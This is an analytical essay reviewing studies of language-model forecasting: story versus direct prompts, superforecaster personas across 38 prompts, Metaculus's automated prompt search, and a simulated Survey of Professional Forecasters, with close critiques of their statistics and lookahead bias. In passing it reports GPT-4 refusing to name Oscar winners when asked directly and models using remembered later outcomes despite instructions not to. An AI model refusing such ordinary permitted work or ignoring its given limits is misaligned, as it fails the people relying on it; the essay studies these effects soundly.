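In the paper's breakdown by category, o3-pro's results for the main set appear in the wrong tables. The average of the category scores in its "direct" row, weighted by the number of questions, is 0.203, which is its overall score for stories. The same calculation for the "story" row gives 0.139.

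### The comparison with human experts

Lu writes in the abstract that the leading models "still significantly underperform a group of experts". The experts were ten people with good records whom Metaculus paid to forecast some of the same questions. Lu reports a score of 0.0225 for the experts and 0.1352 for o3, but these numbers measure different things.

For o3, Lu calculated the squared error of the median of five forecasts on each question, then averaged the errors over all the questions. The experts' 0.0225 appears to be their median squared error across questions. They answered 157 questions, an odd number, so the median is one question's score, and a forecast 15 percentage points from the outcome scores exactly 0.0225. Lu also reports the experts' mean score, 0.1573.

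Three invented forecasts show how such a large difference can arise. Suppose an expert gives 10%, 15% and 70% to three events, and none of them happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.0225 and 0.49, with a median of 0.0225 and a mean of 0.174. The median would stay the same if the third forecast were 99%, so it doesn't reflect the size of the expert's worst errors, which the Brier score is designed to penalize.

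o3's mean score of 0.135 is slightly better than the experts' 0.157, but this doesn't show that o3 was the better forecaster. The experts' score has a standard error of 0.019 and covers only 157 of the 334 questions, and those may have been harder or easier than the rest. On the hold-out set, the experts' mean was 0.122 on 41 questions, while o3-pro scored 0.131 on all 130. A fair comparison would need the models' scores on the questions the experts answered, and Lu does not report them.

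Superforecasters clearly beat the models of 2023 and 2024 on ForecastBench, so the experts may have been better here too, but Lu's figures do not show it. The error does not affect the comparison between stories and direct prompts, because Lu scored both the same way.

### Why the Oscars stories did better

Refusals are the best-supported explanation for the conflict. GPT-4 often declined to pick an Oscar winner when asked directly, but named one when asked for a story. Lu's direct prompt requires a probability in a fixed format, and the only missing answers Lu reports are to nine questions about China and Taiwan, which DeepSeek's official service would not answer. A direct prompt can also forbid refusals. The prompts in *FutureWorld* (2026), a benchmark of daily forecasting questions, include the line "Do not say 'I cannot predict the future.'"

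The lack of refusals to get around could explain why stories lost their advantage, but not why they did worse than direct prompts. The 150-word limit may be part of the reason, because it leaves little room for past frequencies and opposing arguments. However, stories hurt o3 more than they hurt GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o, even though o3 is the only reasoning model of the three and works through a problem before it starts its answer. Lu did not run an ablation, such as a longer script or a direct prompt limited to 150 words.

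Whether stories help may also depend on the type of question. An awards ceremony, which ends with someone announcing a winner, is a more natural scene for a story than a recall of egg products. Lu's "arts and recreation" category allows a rough check. On its 16 questions in the main set, seven of the twelve models did better with stories (after correcting the o3-pro mix-up). On its six questions in the hold-out set, only four did. These samples are too small to show that stories suit entertainment questions.

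Another difference is that Lu supplied news articles and Pham and Cunningham did not. If stories help a model recall relevant facts from its training data, they should help less when the prompt already contains those facts. The same would apply if the Oscars stories had drawn out results that leaked into the training data. Testing this would require rerunning Lu's prompts without the articles.

The models had also changed, as developers had spent two years training them to answer difficult questions directly. Lu's study includes none of the 2023 models. The most similar model it tested is GPT-4o, and the results are inconclusive: stories barely worsened its score on the main set but worsened it by 0.036 on the hold-out set.

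### Do models treat the future as fiction?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which is about using language models safely as predictors, suggests a reason why asking for text from the future might fail. Given a prompt that looks like an article from 2050, a model could work out what the world will probably be like by then. But all its training texts come from the past, and the articles with future dates are mostly fiction, so the model might instead write what a present-day author would invent.

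Their best guess was that the models of the time mostly did the latter. They asked text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected excerpts dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same text with an earlier date.

The evidence is weak, as Hubinger and his co-authors acknowledge. The model sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted it again when they changed the date to 2100. It also missed obvious signs of forgery, such as snow in New York in July or midterm elections in an odd-numbered year. They only "weakly believe" that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. They also removed from their paper an example that used a future date, because further tests convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real.

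Later models have behaved similarly. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 in November 2025, its replies kept giving the year as 2024 and included accusations that he was trying to trick it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model had no internet access at first and stopped disputing the date once it could search online.

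The problem persisted even with a search tool. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, February 2026) quotes extracts from Gemini 3's reasoning about current events. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model found news from 2026, and its reasoning included the comment that this news "screams alternate reality or satire". It still gave the right answer, and according to the post it nearly always reached a reasonable one. These are anecdotes about one model, but they show that a model can mistake real news for fiction and still use it correctly.

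*RealFactBench* (2025), a fact-checking test, provides less direct evidence. GPT-4o correctly judged 70% of claims from before 2024 but only 49% of those from 2025. GPT-4o may tend to treat recent events as invented, but not knowing about them would explain the drop just as well.

The hypothesis alone does not explain Lu's result. The direct prompt also gives a date after the model's training cutoff and includes news from that period, so a model that discounts such material should do worse under both prompts. The story prompt differs by openly asking for a film script, so the model doesn't need to infer from the date that it is writing fiction. The Oscars prompts also asked for fictional scenes set after the cutoff, and GPT-4 did well with them.

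A better test would keep Lu's questions and news but ask for a factual news report dated the day after the event. If the report scored as well as the direct prompt, the request for fiction would be the likely cause of the film script's worse score. If it scored as badly as the script, the future date or the use of hindsight would be more likely causes. No published study appears to have tried this or repeated Lu's comparison on 2026 models.

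## Telling the model it is a superforecaster: a test of 38 prompts

Lu's direct prompt begins by telling the model that it is a superforecaster, as do prompts in several other forecasting studies. The usual argument for such personas, as *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) describes it, is that a role puts the task in context and so activates more relevant knowledge in the model. Philipp Schoenegger, Cameron Jones, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers tested this opening and dozens of other instructions in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. The persona did not measurably change accuracy, and a few instructions that sound like good advice made forecasts worse.

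### One hundred questions and a one-sentence baseline

The first study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench. All the questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training cutoffs, which were July 2024 or earlier. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to reduce random variation.

The researchers' baseline was a one-sentence prompt asking for a probability between 0% and 100% in the form "Forecast: X%". The other 37 prompts each added or changed an instruction. The changes included assigning the model a persona, asking for historical frequencies, telling the model to take a deep breath, and promising it a tip. For each question and model, the researchers subtracted the baseline's squared error from the other prompt's, so a negative difference means the change helped.

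The models received no news articles, which limited how much any prompt could help. One question was whether the average temperature at Clermont-Ferrand airport would be higher on December 15 than on December 8. Without a weather forecast, a model could do little better than guess, whatever the prompt. The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, not far below the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

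If none of the 37 prompts had any effect, about two would still look significant by luck at the usual 5% threshold. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 37, the second smallest by 37/2, the third by 37/3, and so on. Their preregistered main analysis also allowed the average difference to vary between questions and between models. After correction, only two prompts differed significantly from the baseline, and both were worse.

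The paper's table appears to apply this correction twice. The most successful prompt, which asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur, improved the score by 0.014. Its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.010. Multiplying that by 37/3 gives 0.128, which the table lists as the uncorrected value, next to a "corrected" value of 0.774. This prompt and a few others were therefore significant before correction, contrary to what the paper states. None of them remains significant after a single correction, so the paper's main conclusion still holds.

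A simpler analysis, also registered in advance, treated every forecast as independent. After correction, it showed significant gains from three prompts, one asking for a frequency out of 100, one for a starting estimate based on similar past events, and one for a general principle to guide the reasoning. This evidence is weaker because the same questions recur across the four models.

### The parts of a superforecaster prompt

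A second study tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. One of the prompts was the long persona prompt from the study of a twelve-model crowd, which is worded much like Lu's direct prompt. It opens with the claim "you are a superforecaster who has a strong track record of accurate forecasting", then states the scoring goal and explains what the Brier score rewards. The rest sets out a procedure that covers arguments on each side, past frequencies, recent news, and the "10 commandments" of superforecasting from a book that Tetlock co-wrote.

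Another prompt, from an earlier forecasting system, describes the model as "an expert superforecaster, familiar with the work of Tetlock and others". It requires a probability under all circumstances, with the base rate (how often such events happen) as the fallback if the model can't answer, and allows no other output.

The table compares these two prompts with others that contain roughly one part each. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but its estimates and test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.0055. The intervals below use that standard error and are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

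| Prompt | Main content | Change in Brier score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short superforecaster persona | Identity | −0.001 | −0.012 to +0.010 |
| Base rate first | Procedure | −0.011 | −0.022 to −0.001 |
| Pros and cons | Procedure | −0.009 | −0.020 to +0.002 |
| Scoring rule | Brier score explained | +0.006 | −0.004 to +0.017 |
| Long superforecaster persona | All three parts | −0.002 | −0.013 to +0.008 |
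| "Familiar with the work of Tetlock" | Identity and base-rate fallback | +0.006 | −0.005 to +0.016 |

The procedural instructions look the most promising, though the evidence for them is weak. The short persona prompt comes closest to testing identity alone. It says "You are a highly accurate superforecaster, known for making well-calibrated predictions", then "Then provide" and the request for a probability. The word "then" might encourage a model to write some reasoning first. The deep-breath prompt has the same form without a persona, and it changed the score by −0.005, so the persona did no better than an instruction with no forecasting content.

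The persona did change the forecasts, moving them further from 50%. Their average distance from 50% was 13.4 percentage points under the baseline prompt, 14.6 under the deep-breath prompt and 17.1 under the short persona. Bolder forecasts can leave the Brier score unchanged. For example, if a set of events happens 65% of the time, forecasting 67% for each gives the same expected score as forecasting 63%, because both are two points from the true frequency.

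The design can isolate the effect of a part only when a prompt uses that part alone. The researchers did not test the long prompt without its opening claim that the model is a superforecaster, so they could not measure what that claim adds to the rest. The closest comparison is a prompt that combines base rates, pros and cons, imagined scenarios and a frequency out of 100, with no persona or scoring rule. It changed the score by −0.009, compared with −0.002 for the long persona prompt. The difference is too small to mean much, but it gives no sign that the persona helps.

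Explaining the scoring rule did not help either. Another prompt offered a $100 tip for a forecast of 0% or 100%, shrinking to nothing at 50%. A forecaster who cared only about the tip would always answer 0% or 100%, but the models' forecasts under this prompt were only 16 points from 50% on average.

Another prompt is relevant to why Lu's stories did badly. It asks the model to imagine that a year has passed and the event has definitely happened, and to explain how. The model then does the same for the event not happening before it gives a forecast. The score changed by −0.008, with an interval from −0.019 to +0.003. Imagined hindsight therefore seems harmless when the model considers both outcomes and still gives its probability as usual.

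Schoenegger and colleagues built some of the longer prompts by combining the instructions that had done best in the first study. None of these combinations beat the baseline significantly in the main analysis, even though reusing the same questions should have favored them. Asking for a base rate and asking for step-by-step reasoning had each improved the score by 0.011, but using both changed it by 0.000. The two added models may explain some of the difference, but it would also be expected if the earlier gains were partly luck.

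### Reasoning instructions that lowered accuracy

The two prompts that significantly worsened scores in the first study both told the models how to reason. The "Bayesian reasoning" prompt asked for a prior probability (an initial estimate), an update for each new piece of information, and a final probability. It worsened the score by 0.030 (interval 0.019 to 0.041). The researchers suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the probabilistic reasoning behind it.

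Double counting may be part of the problem. The prompt supplied no new information, so the models had to supply their own evidence. Suppose a model starts at 50% and lists three facts, each doubling the odds. The odds go from 1:1 to 8:1, or 89%. If the three facts are really one fact reworded, the odds should be only 2:1, or 67%. Forecasts under this prompt were on average 19.9 points from 50%, the most extreme of all 38 prompts. That fits this explanation but does not prove it.

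Under the other harmful prompt, the model had to propose five candidate answers, evaluate each, and choose the most promising one. This prompt worsened the score by 0.033 (0.022 to 0.044). The researchers think this happened because models struggle to propose and judge competing predictions within a single reply. Choosing one answer also gives up the benefit of averaging the five.

In the second study, the only prompt with a significant effect was one that superforecasters had written for ForecastBench. It has the model state odds, think of two or three related statements, revise the odds assuming each is true, and settle on a final number. This worsened the score by 0.023 (0.012 to 0.034), although it did not survive correction in the simpler analysis. The final step may have caused some of the damage because it requires converting odds into a percentage, and odds of 1 to 4 (20%) are easy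 to mistake for 25%.

### Metaculus's automated search for better prompts

Schoenegger and his co-authors wrote most of their prompts by hand, so a better one may exist. In *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (2025), Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, used software to search for one. He used Gemini 2.5 Pro and the search service Perplexity to draft 25 prompts and scored each on 112 open questions. Gemini then altered and combined the five best to make 25 more, and Wilson repeated the process until he had tried 100 prompts. He tested the top prompts on another 230 questions. Unlike in the 38-prompt study, the models received recent news.

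Because the questions were still open, Wilson scored each forecast by its agreement with the Metaculus community's forecast. If the community gives a probability c and the model gives p, the score is

100 × [c × (log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c) × (log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

Higher scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0. If the community forecast is 70%, a model's forecast of 70% scores about 12, while a forecast of 95% scores about −35. Copying the community forecast on every test question would have scored 38.8. The table gives the results with 90% confidence intervals.

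| Model | Baseline prompt | Optimized prompt 1 | Optimized prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 0.4 ± 7.1 | 11.7 ± 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 ± 6.3 | 21.5 ± 4.0 | 19.7 ± 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 16.3 ± 6.6 | 18.1 ± 3.5 |

Only the smallest model improved significantly, and its baseline was worse than always forecasting 50%. GPT-4.1 improved moderately, but the intervals overlapped, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did not improve. The prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 also beat the baseline on GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, from the same developer, but fell below it on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. A prompt may therefore help only certain models, though Metaculus calls this finding tentative.

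These results provide little evidence about the effect of identity, because the optimized prompts were compared with a baseline that already assigned one. The baseline begins "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job" and instructs the model to give the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer. The best optimized prompts for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on having the model attack and defend its own forecast.

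The gain for GPT-4.1 did not carry over to real outcomes. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that its optimized prompt averaged 2.76 points per question over about 350 questions in a live tournament in fall 2025, compared with 4.71 for the baseline. Possible reasons are that some community forecasts were out of date and that the live bots averaged several forecasts where the optimizer had used one. The search had also rewarded agreement with the community rather than accuracy. The two projects had similar results with Bayesian prompts. In both rounds of Metaculus's experiments, prompts with "Bayesian" in their title did worse than the baseline.

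### Expert personas on newer models

Schoenegger and his co-authors write in their second study that the effects were largely the same with the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini included, but they don't report results for those two models separately.

Metaculus's tournaments provide indirect evidence on later models. In the second quarter of 2025, one of Metaculus's own bots finished second. These bots did one internet search, ran a simple prompt five times and combined the answers. Those with the newest models had ranked in the top six for four quarters in a row. Metaculus concluded that models matter more than prompts. It also tried combining several personas, in one informal bot and one unpublished experiment with a sample of 30, and found little or no improvement.

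Procedures such as calculating base rates do a little better in the same data. Among prize-winning bots in the fall of 2025, those whose makers calculated base rates rigorously tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.38). Careful makers may also have done other things well, so the base rates may not have caused the higher scores.

Some recent forecasting research has dropped the persona. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses a one-line request for a probability from 0 to 100. The prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) explains the Brier scoring rule in detail and tells the model to maximize its score.

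Expert personas can make models less accurate on factual questions. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave twelve personas to six open models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small Mistral model was asked for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but miscounted the outcomes when told it was a mathematics expert.

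The same personas improved writing, formatting and the refusal of harmful requests. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. They found that another model rated answers higher when they were written with a science persona, because the persona added structure, though it added no new knowledge. If the same is true of forecasts, a persona could make the written reasoning look more expert without making the probability more accurate.

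Two of the six were reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On reasoning, coding and science tasks, every persona improved these two models' answers, and an expert persona matched to the task did no better than a random one. The researchers attribute the gain to the extra text in the prompt. All six models are far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, so the size of these effects may not carry over. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) also describes the wider evidence as mixed and cites an earlier study in which personas did not reliably improve factual answers.

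### What the null result means

Superforecasters owe much of their accuracy to habits such as looking up past frequencies, following the news and revising estimates. Telling a model that it is a superforecaster gives it none of the facts that these habits turn up, and did not noticeably improve the average forecast on these 100 questions.

The superforecaster label may also add little, because a request for a probability might be enough to make the model answer as a careful forecaster would. This is most plausible for reasoning models, which work through a question whether or not the prompt tells them to. It is less plausible for the four models in the first study, because the short persona moved their forecasts away from 50%. Comparing the reasoning that models write with and without the persona would test this more directly than comparing scores.

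The result does not rule out an effect. The interval for the short persona extends to an improvement of about 0.012, slightly more than the GPT-5.1 forecaster in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* gained from averaging ten runs. The persona could also help one model and hurt another, which an average across models would not show. And a job title is much less detailed than the biographies that other researchers have written for simulated economists.

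## Simulating the US Survey of Professional Forecasters

In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) gave a language model personas based on the survey's real panelists, with far more detail than a job title. They report that the simulated panel's median forecast was often more accurate than the human panel's. The personas explain little of this accuracy, which depends more on the data and human forecasts in the prompt. Some of it may also come from the model's memory of the actual outcomes.

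### The survey and its members

The *Survey of Professional Forecasters* is the longest-running quarterly survey of American economic forecasts. It began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. About 40 economists from banks, consulting firms, universities and industry groups forecast 23 measures of the economy, such as GDP, unemployment and inflation. They forecast the current quarter (a "nowcast", since the official figure is not out yet), the next four quarters, and several full years.

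The survey is good for testing personas because the Philadelphia Fed publishes every individual forecast, so researchers can compare whole panels as well as averages. The bank also keeps economic data as they stood before later revisions, so researchers can show a model roughly what a forecaster could have seen.

The survey publishes forecasts under identification numbers instead of names, which encourages participants to answer honestly without worrying about their reputations. The Philadelphia Fed thanks most participants by name, but researchers cannot match those names to individual forecasts. They therefore cannot compare a simulated economist's forecasts with those of the real economist.

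The forecasts are point estimates rather than probabilities, so the Brier score does not apply. Hansen and colleagues use the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who misses the unemployment rate by 0.2 in one quarter and 0.4 in the next has a mean absolute error of 0.3 percentage points.

### How the researchers built the panel

The researchers collected names from the Philadelphia Fed's acknowledgments, which go back to 1999, and looked up each person on LinkedIn and in other public sources. Each persona prompt gives the forecaster's real name, university, degree, graduation year, job title, employer, location, country of origin and social media presence. The paper gives the fictional example of a senior quantitative analyst at a Boston asset manager with a master's degree from the University of New Hampshire.

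The rest of the prompt contains the date, the latest economic data, the human panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter, and an instruction to use no information from after that date. The main model, GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 1.0, answered all 100 quarterly surveys from 1999 to 2023.

Hansen and colleagues also tried four other models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and biographies of up to 200 words that left out the person's name. They describe the results as similar but did not publish the figures.

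### Accuracy against the human panel

The table compares the errors of the two panels' median forecasts, with the simulated panel first. Errors are in percentage points unless the table gives another unit.

| Variable | Current quarter | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 1.84 / 1.98 | 2.36 / 2.14 | 2.03 / 2.06 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.31 / 0.38 | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.91 / 0.94 |
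| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 0.35 / 0.26 | 0.53 / 0.43 | 1.15 / 1.21 |
| Ten-year Treasury bond rate | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.48 / 0.51 | 0.76 / 0.88 |
| Real GDP ($ billion) | 91 / 126 | 170 / 209 | 524 / 568 |
| Payroll employment (thousands) | 252 / 465 | 933 / 805 | 2,327 / 1,938 |

The results tables cover 22 of the 23 variables. The simulated panel had the smaller error on 12 of them for the current quarter, 16 for one quarter ahead and 17 for four quarters ahead. Its four-quarter advantage was often small, such as 1% for inflation and 3% for unemployment. Four-quarter forecasts from neighboring surveys also cover mostly the same months, so 100 surveys provide far fewer than 100 independent tests.

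The results for two variables look unreliable. Both panels missed the GDP price index, which averages only 92, by about 22 points at every horizon. On real consumer spending, the simulated panel's nowcast error was 15 times the human panel's. The government occasionally changes the base year for both series, so the researchers may have compared figures with different base years.

The accuracy claims differ between versions of the study. In a January 2025 abstract, Hansen and colleagues wrote that the model's forecasts "align closely" with human ones and often outperform them. In the February 2025 draft, which contains the detailed tables, they claimed "superior accuracy". In their conference slides from November 2025, the simulated panel is still more accurate than the human forecasters.

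Hansen and colleagues claim less in the abstract on Horton's website, saying only that the panel "replicates" the human survey's accuracy, dispersion and forecast revisions. This abstract appears to be the newest, although the page lists December 2024 as its last update.

### Dispersion and revisions

The February draft only partly supports the claim about dispersion. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the standard deviation of the simulated forecasts was 0.57 percentage points larger than that of the human forecasts for inflation and 0.15 points smaller for unemployment. Four quarters ahead, the differences shrank to 0.04 points for inflation and 0.10 points for unemployment.

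These figures appear to pool forecasts from all 25 years, so they mix disagreement among forecasters with changes in the economy. Forecasters who agreed perfectly in every survey would still produce a large standard deviation if inflation was 1% in one year and 8% in another. Hansen and colleagues also plot individual forecasts for four separate quarters. The simulated spreads match the real ones well for some variables and badly for others, with no clear difference between calm and turbulent times.

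Some of the spread is just error. The two panels had the same median forecast of housing starts one quarter ahead, but the simulated panel's mean was 2.4 million higher, in a series that averages 1.3 million. A few simulated forecasters probably answered in thousands instead of millions. Such answers increase measured disagreement while barely affecting the median.

At a temperature of 1.0, the same persona would give different answers on different runs. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, a discussion of the study at a Bank of Spain conference, Paredes (2025) asked how temperature affects the disagreement and whether the disagreement can be interpreted at all. Separating random variation between runs from differences between personas would require many runs of each persona, which the study does not report.

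The draft does not test revisions, which are changes in the forecast for a given quarter from one survey to the next. Economists usually check whether revisions predict forecast errors. If a panel raises its inflation forecast from 2.0% to 2.4% and inflation turns out to be 2.6%, the panel moved its forecast in the right direction but not far enough. A panel that regularly does this is underreacting to news. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* describes an influential study by Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) that found this pattern in the human survey's inflation forecasts.

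It is unclear whether models do the same. Paredes thought the simulated median seemed to overreact. An earlier study had a model form expectations from *Wall Street Journal* articles and found that it underreacted much as the human consensus does. The study's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *What do LLMs expect for the economy?* (2023).

The simulated panel's revisions are also hard to interpret. The prompts include the human panel's previous median but not the simulated forecaster's own previous answer, so a simulated "revision" is the difference between two separate answers rather than an update to the earlier one.

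### What each input contributed

Hansen and colleagues ran three cumulative ablations, removing first the personas, then the real-time data, and then the past medians. The table gives each ablation's error as a multiple of the error with the full prompt, for the current quarter and for four quarters ahead.

| Variable | No personas | Also no real-time data | Also no past medians |
|---|---|---|---|
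| Consumer price inflation | 0.90 / 1.02 | 1.09 / 1.02 | 1.09 / 1.13 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.02 / 1.02 | 1.20 / 1.02 | 1.12 / 1.10 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 1.09 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.03 | 1.07 / 1.08 |
| Real GDP | 1.15 / 1.04 | 1.37 / 1.08 | 7.57 / 1.53 |
| Average of 22 variables | 1.14 / 1.06 | 1.31 / 1.06 | 8.88 / 2.52 |

Hansen and colleagues emphasize that removing the personas raised the median forecast's error for real GDP by 15% for the current quarter and 4% for four quarters ahead. Across all variables, the average increases were 14% and 6%, or 11% and 3% without the unreliable series on consumer spending. Only 5 of the 44 differences were significant at the 5% level, and the nowcast of inflation improved without personas.

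Even this small effect may not be due to the personas. The full panel's forecast is the median of roughly 50 answers per survey, and the paper does not report how many answers the version without personas used. If it used fewer, the panel would have gained from averaging more answers, even if the personas had no effect. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, found no measurable advantage from personas in a similar test on the European Central Bank's survey.

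**Real-time data.** The paper reports that the error for real GDP rose by 8 to 37% without the real-time data, but that includes the effect of removing the personas. With the personas already removed, removing the data added about 19% to the error for the current quarter and 4% for four quarters ahead. For 13 of the 22 variables, the nowcast was more accurate without the data. The largest improvement was in consumer spending, where the error fell from about $2,600 billion to about $100 billion. This fits the suspicion that the data and the past medians used different base years.

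Hansen and colleagues attribute a 53 to 757% increase in the error for real GDP to the removal of past medians. The upper figure should be 657%, since an error 7.57 times as large is 657% larger. Both figures also come from a model that had lost all three inputs. No version kept the real-time data and removed only the medians.

Much of the loss of accuracy came from variables measured in large amounts, such as GDP in billions of dollars. Without a recent figure, a model has to guess the level of GDP and the base year as well as its growth. Removing the medians made little difference for interest rates, inflation and unemployment. The medians may have helped mainly by giving the model a starting number, which the real-time data could probably have provided too.

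### Latent information or a copied consensus

In the February draft, Hansen and colleagues argue that the model beats people by extracting information hidden in their past forecasts. They write the outcome as

y = f(x, z) + ε

where x is published data, z is what forecasters know from experience, private insight and intuition, and ε is unpredictable. A human forecast is f(x, z) plus that person's bias. The model cannot observe z, but last quarter's median forecast reflects what the panel knew then. In their view, the model uses this knowledge and avoids some of the panel's bias.

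Human forecasts contain information that the panel itself fails to use. Alves, Areosa and Carvalho (2026), in *Beating the "Pros" with a Semi-structural Model of their own Inflation Forecasts*, used a statistical model of how slowly panel members update to extract better forecasts from the same survey, with half the squared error of the survey average. Extracting this information therefore does not require a language model. Paredes accordingly suggested giving the past medians to ordinary statistical models and comparing their forecasts with those of the simulated panel.

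A model could also forecast well by copying last quarter's median, since the consensus is good, but it would repeat the panel's mistakes too. A model that extracts information departs from the median when the panel is likely to be wrong, and those departures bring its forecasts closer to the outcome.

The published tables contain some evidence of copying. Multiplying the ratios by the full panel's errors gives the model's errors when it had past medians but no personas or real-time data. Its error on real GDP was about $566 billion for four quarters ahead, against $568 billion for the human panel, and about $124 billion for nowcasts, against $126 billion. Across both horizons, 37 of the 44 errors were within 5% of the human panel's. Such similar average errors on so many variables are unlikely to be a coincidence, though they do not prove that the forecasts were the same.

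The match for nowcasts is suspiciously good. The model's error was $124 billion, but copying last quarter's median forecast for the current quarter should have given an error of about $209 billion, the human panel's error one quarter ahead. The prompt may have contained the medians of the survey being simulated, or the human errors may belong to a different quarter than the table states. Either mistake would make the comparison unfair to the human panel.

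The match also counts against the explanation that Hansen and colleagues give. The model had no advantage over the human panel when the prompt contained only past median forecasts, but gained one when real-time data was added. They could reply that the model needs current data to interpret the old forecasts, but the ablations do not test this.

A regression could distinguish copying from extraction. Let m be last quarter's median forecast, a the model's forecast and y the outcome:

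y − m = b(a − m) + error

Suppose the median was 2.5%, the model forecasts 2.8% and inflation turns out to be 3.1%. The model moved 0.3 points from the median, in the right direction. If this happens regularly, b is positive and the departures contain information, whereas a b near zero means they are noise. If a model only copies the median, it never departs from it and b cannot be estimated. Researchers could also change either the medians or the data, and leave the other alone, to see which one the information comes from. If they raised every median by one point, the forecast of a model that copies the median would also rise by one point. Hansen and colleagues report neither an estimate of b nor an experiment of this kind.

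The model sometimes departed from the consensus. In the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when short-term interest rates were close to zero, the human panel kept predicting that they would rise within a year. The simulated panel's forecasts stayed near zero until rates rose in 2015. These forecasts may reflect a correction for a known human bias, an extrapolation of current rates, or training data showing that rates stayed low.

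### How much the model may have remembered

GPT-4o mini's training data extend to October 2023, and nearly all the outcomes in the main test were public by then. As safeguards, Hansen and colleagues told the model to ignore later information and gave it only data available at the time of each forecast. Restricting the data keeps later information out of the prompt but cannot remove what the model learned in training.

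The instruction may not work. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model for past values of economic and financial variables. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), the model often reproduced values from before its cutoff almost exactly. Neither telling it to respect a historical boundary nor masking details in the prompt prevented this.

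Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a way to check whether a model obeys such an instruction. In one example, they tell the model that today is May 15, 2005, give it current figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, and ask for the interest rate a year later. They also tell it not to use any other knowledge from after May 2002. They then repeat the prompt with the same figures and 2002 limit, but with a date long after the model's release.

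A model that follows the instruction not to use what it knows about 2005 or 2006 should give the same range of forecasts both times. None of the models Eliseev and Seleznev tested passed. They name Hansen and colleagues' study among those that depend on this kind of instruction.

Hansen and colleagues tried to rule out memory by asking the model to recall each quarter's figures instead of forecasting them. On average, its recall errors were about 17 times as large as its nowcast errors. But this average mostly reflects variables such as GDP and government spending, whose published levels change with revisions and new base years. For unemployment, interest rates and inflation, recall was about as accurate as the nowcast with the full prompt. The model recalled the ten-year Treasury rate with an average error of about 0.26 percentage points, smaller than the human panel's nowcast error of 0.32.

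A model can benefit from hindsight just by recalling that a recession followed, even if it doesn't recall exact figures. When the model received only the date and none of the three inputs, its nowcast error for unemployment was about 0.35 points, still below the human panel's 0.38. Some of the knowledge it drew on is legitimate, because a real forecaster would also have known the state of the economy at the time, but the experiment cannot separate this from knowledge of later events.

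Even a model that ignored later events would have an unfair advantage on old surveys. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that the model's training data include policy debates, speeches and other context from the period that the prompt does not supply. It would lack this context when forecasting events after its training cutoff, so its past accuracy could overstate its future accuracy.

### The four surveys of 2024

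To avoid the problem, Hansen and colleagues repeated the test on the four surveys of 2024, after the training cutoff. The simulated panel's advantage disappeared. One quarter ahead, its median was more accurate than the human panel's on 7 of the 22 variables, compared with 16 in the main test. Two quarters ahead, it was more accurate on 4. Its nowcast error for unemployment was 0.13 percentage points, against 0.07 for the human panel.

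One year of data is too little to show that the human panel was better. The researchers had outcomes for four nowcasts, three forecasts one quarter ahead and probably only two forecasts two quarters ahead. A test that randomly swaps the two panels' results in four quarters has 16 possible arrangements, so even if one panel won every quarter, the two-sided p-value would be 2/16, or 0.125, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Errors on different variables in the same year also tend to be related, so having 22 variables doesn't make up for having so few quarters.

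The simulated panel's nowcasts were also implausibly accurate. Its average error was 0.00 for eight variables, including consumer spending and net exports. For nominal GDP, which was above $28 trillion, its average error was $0.23 billion, compared with $309 billion for the human panel. The data in the prompt probably included the official figures, since the model's training data ended too early to contain them.

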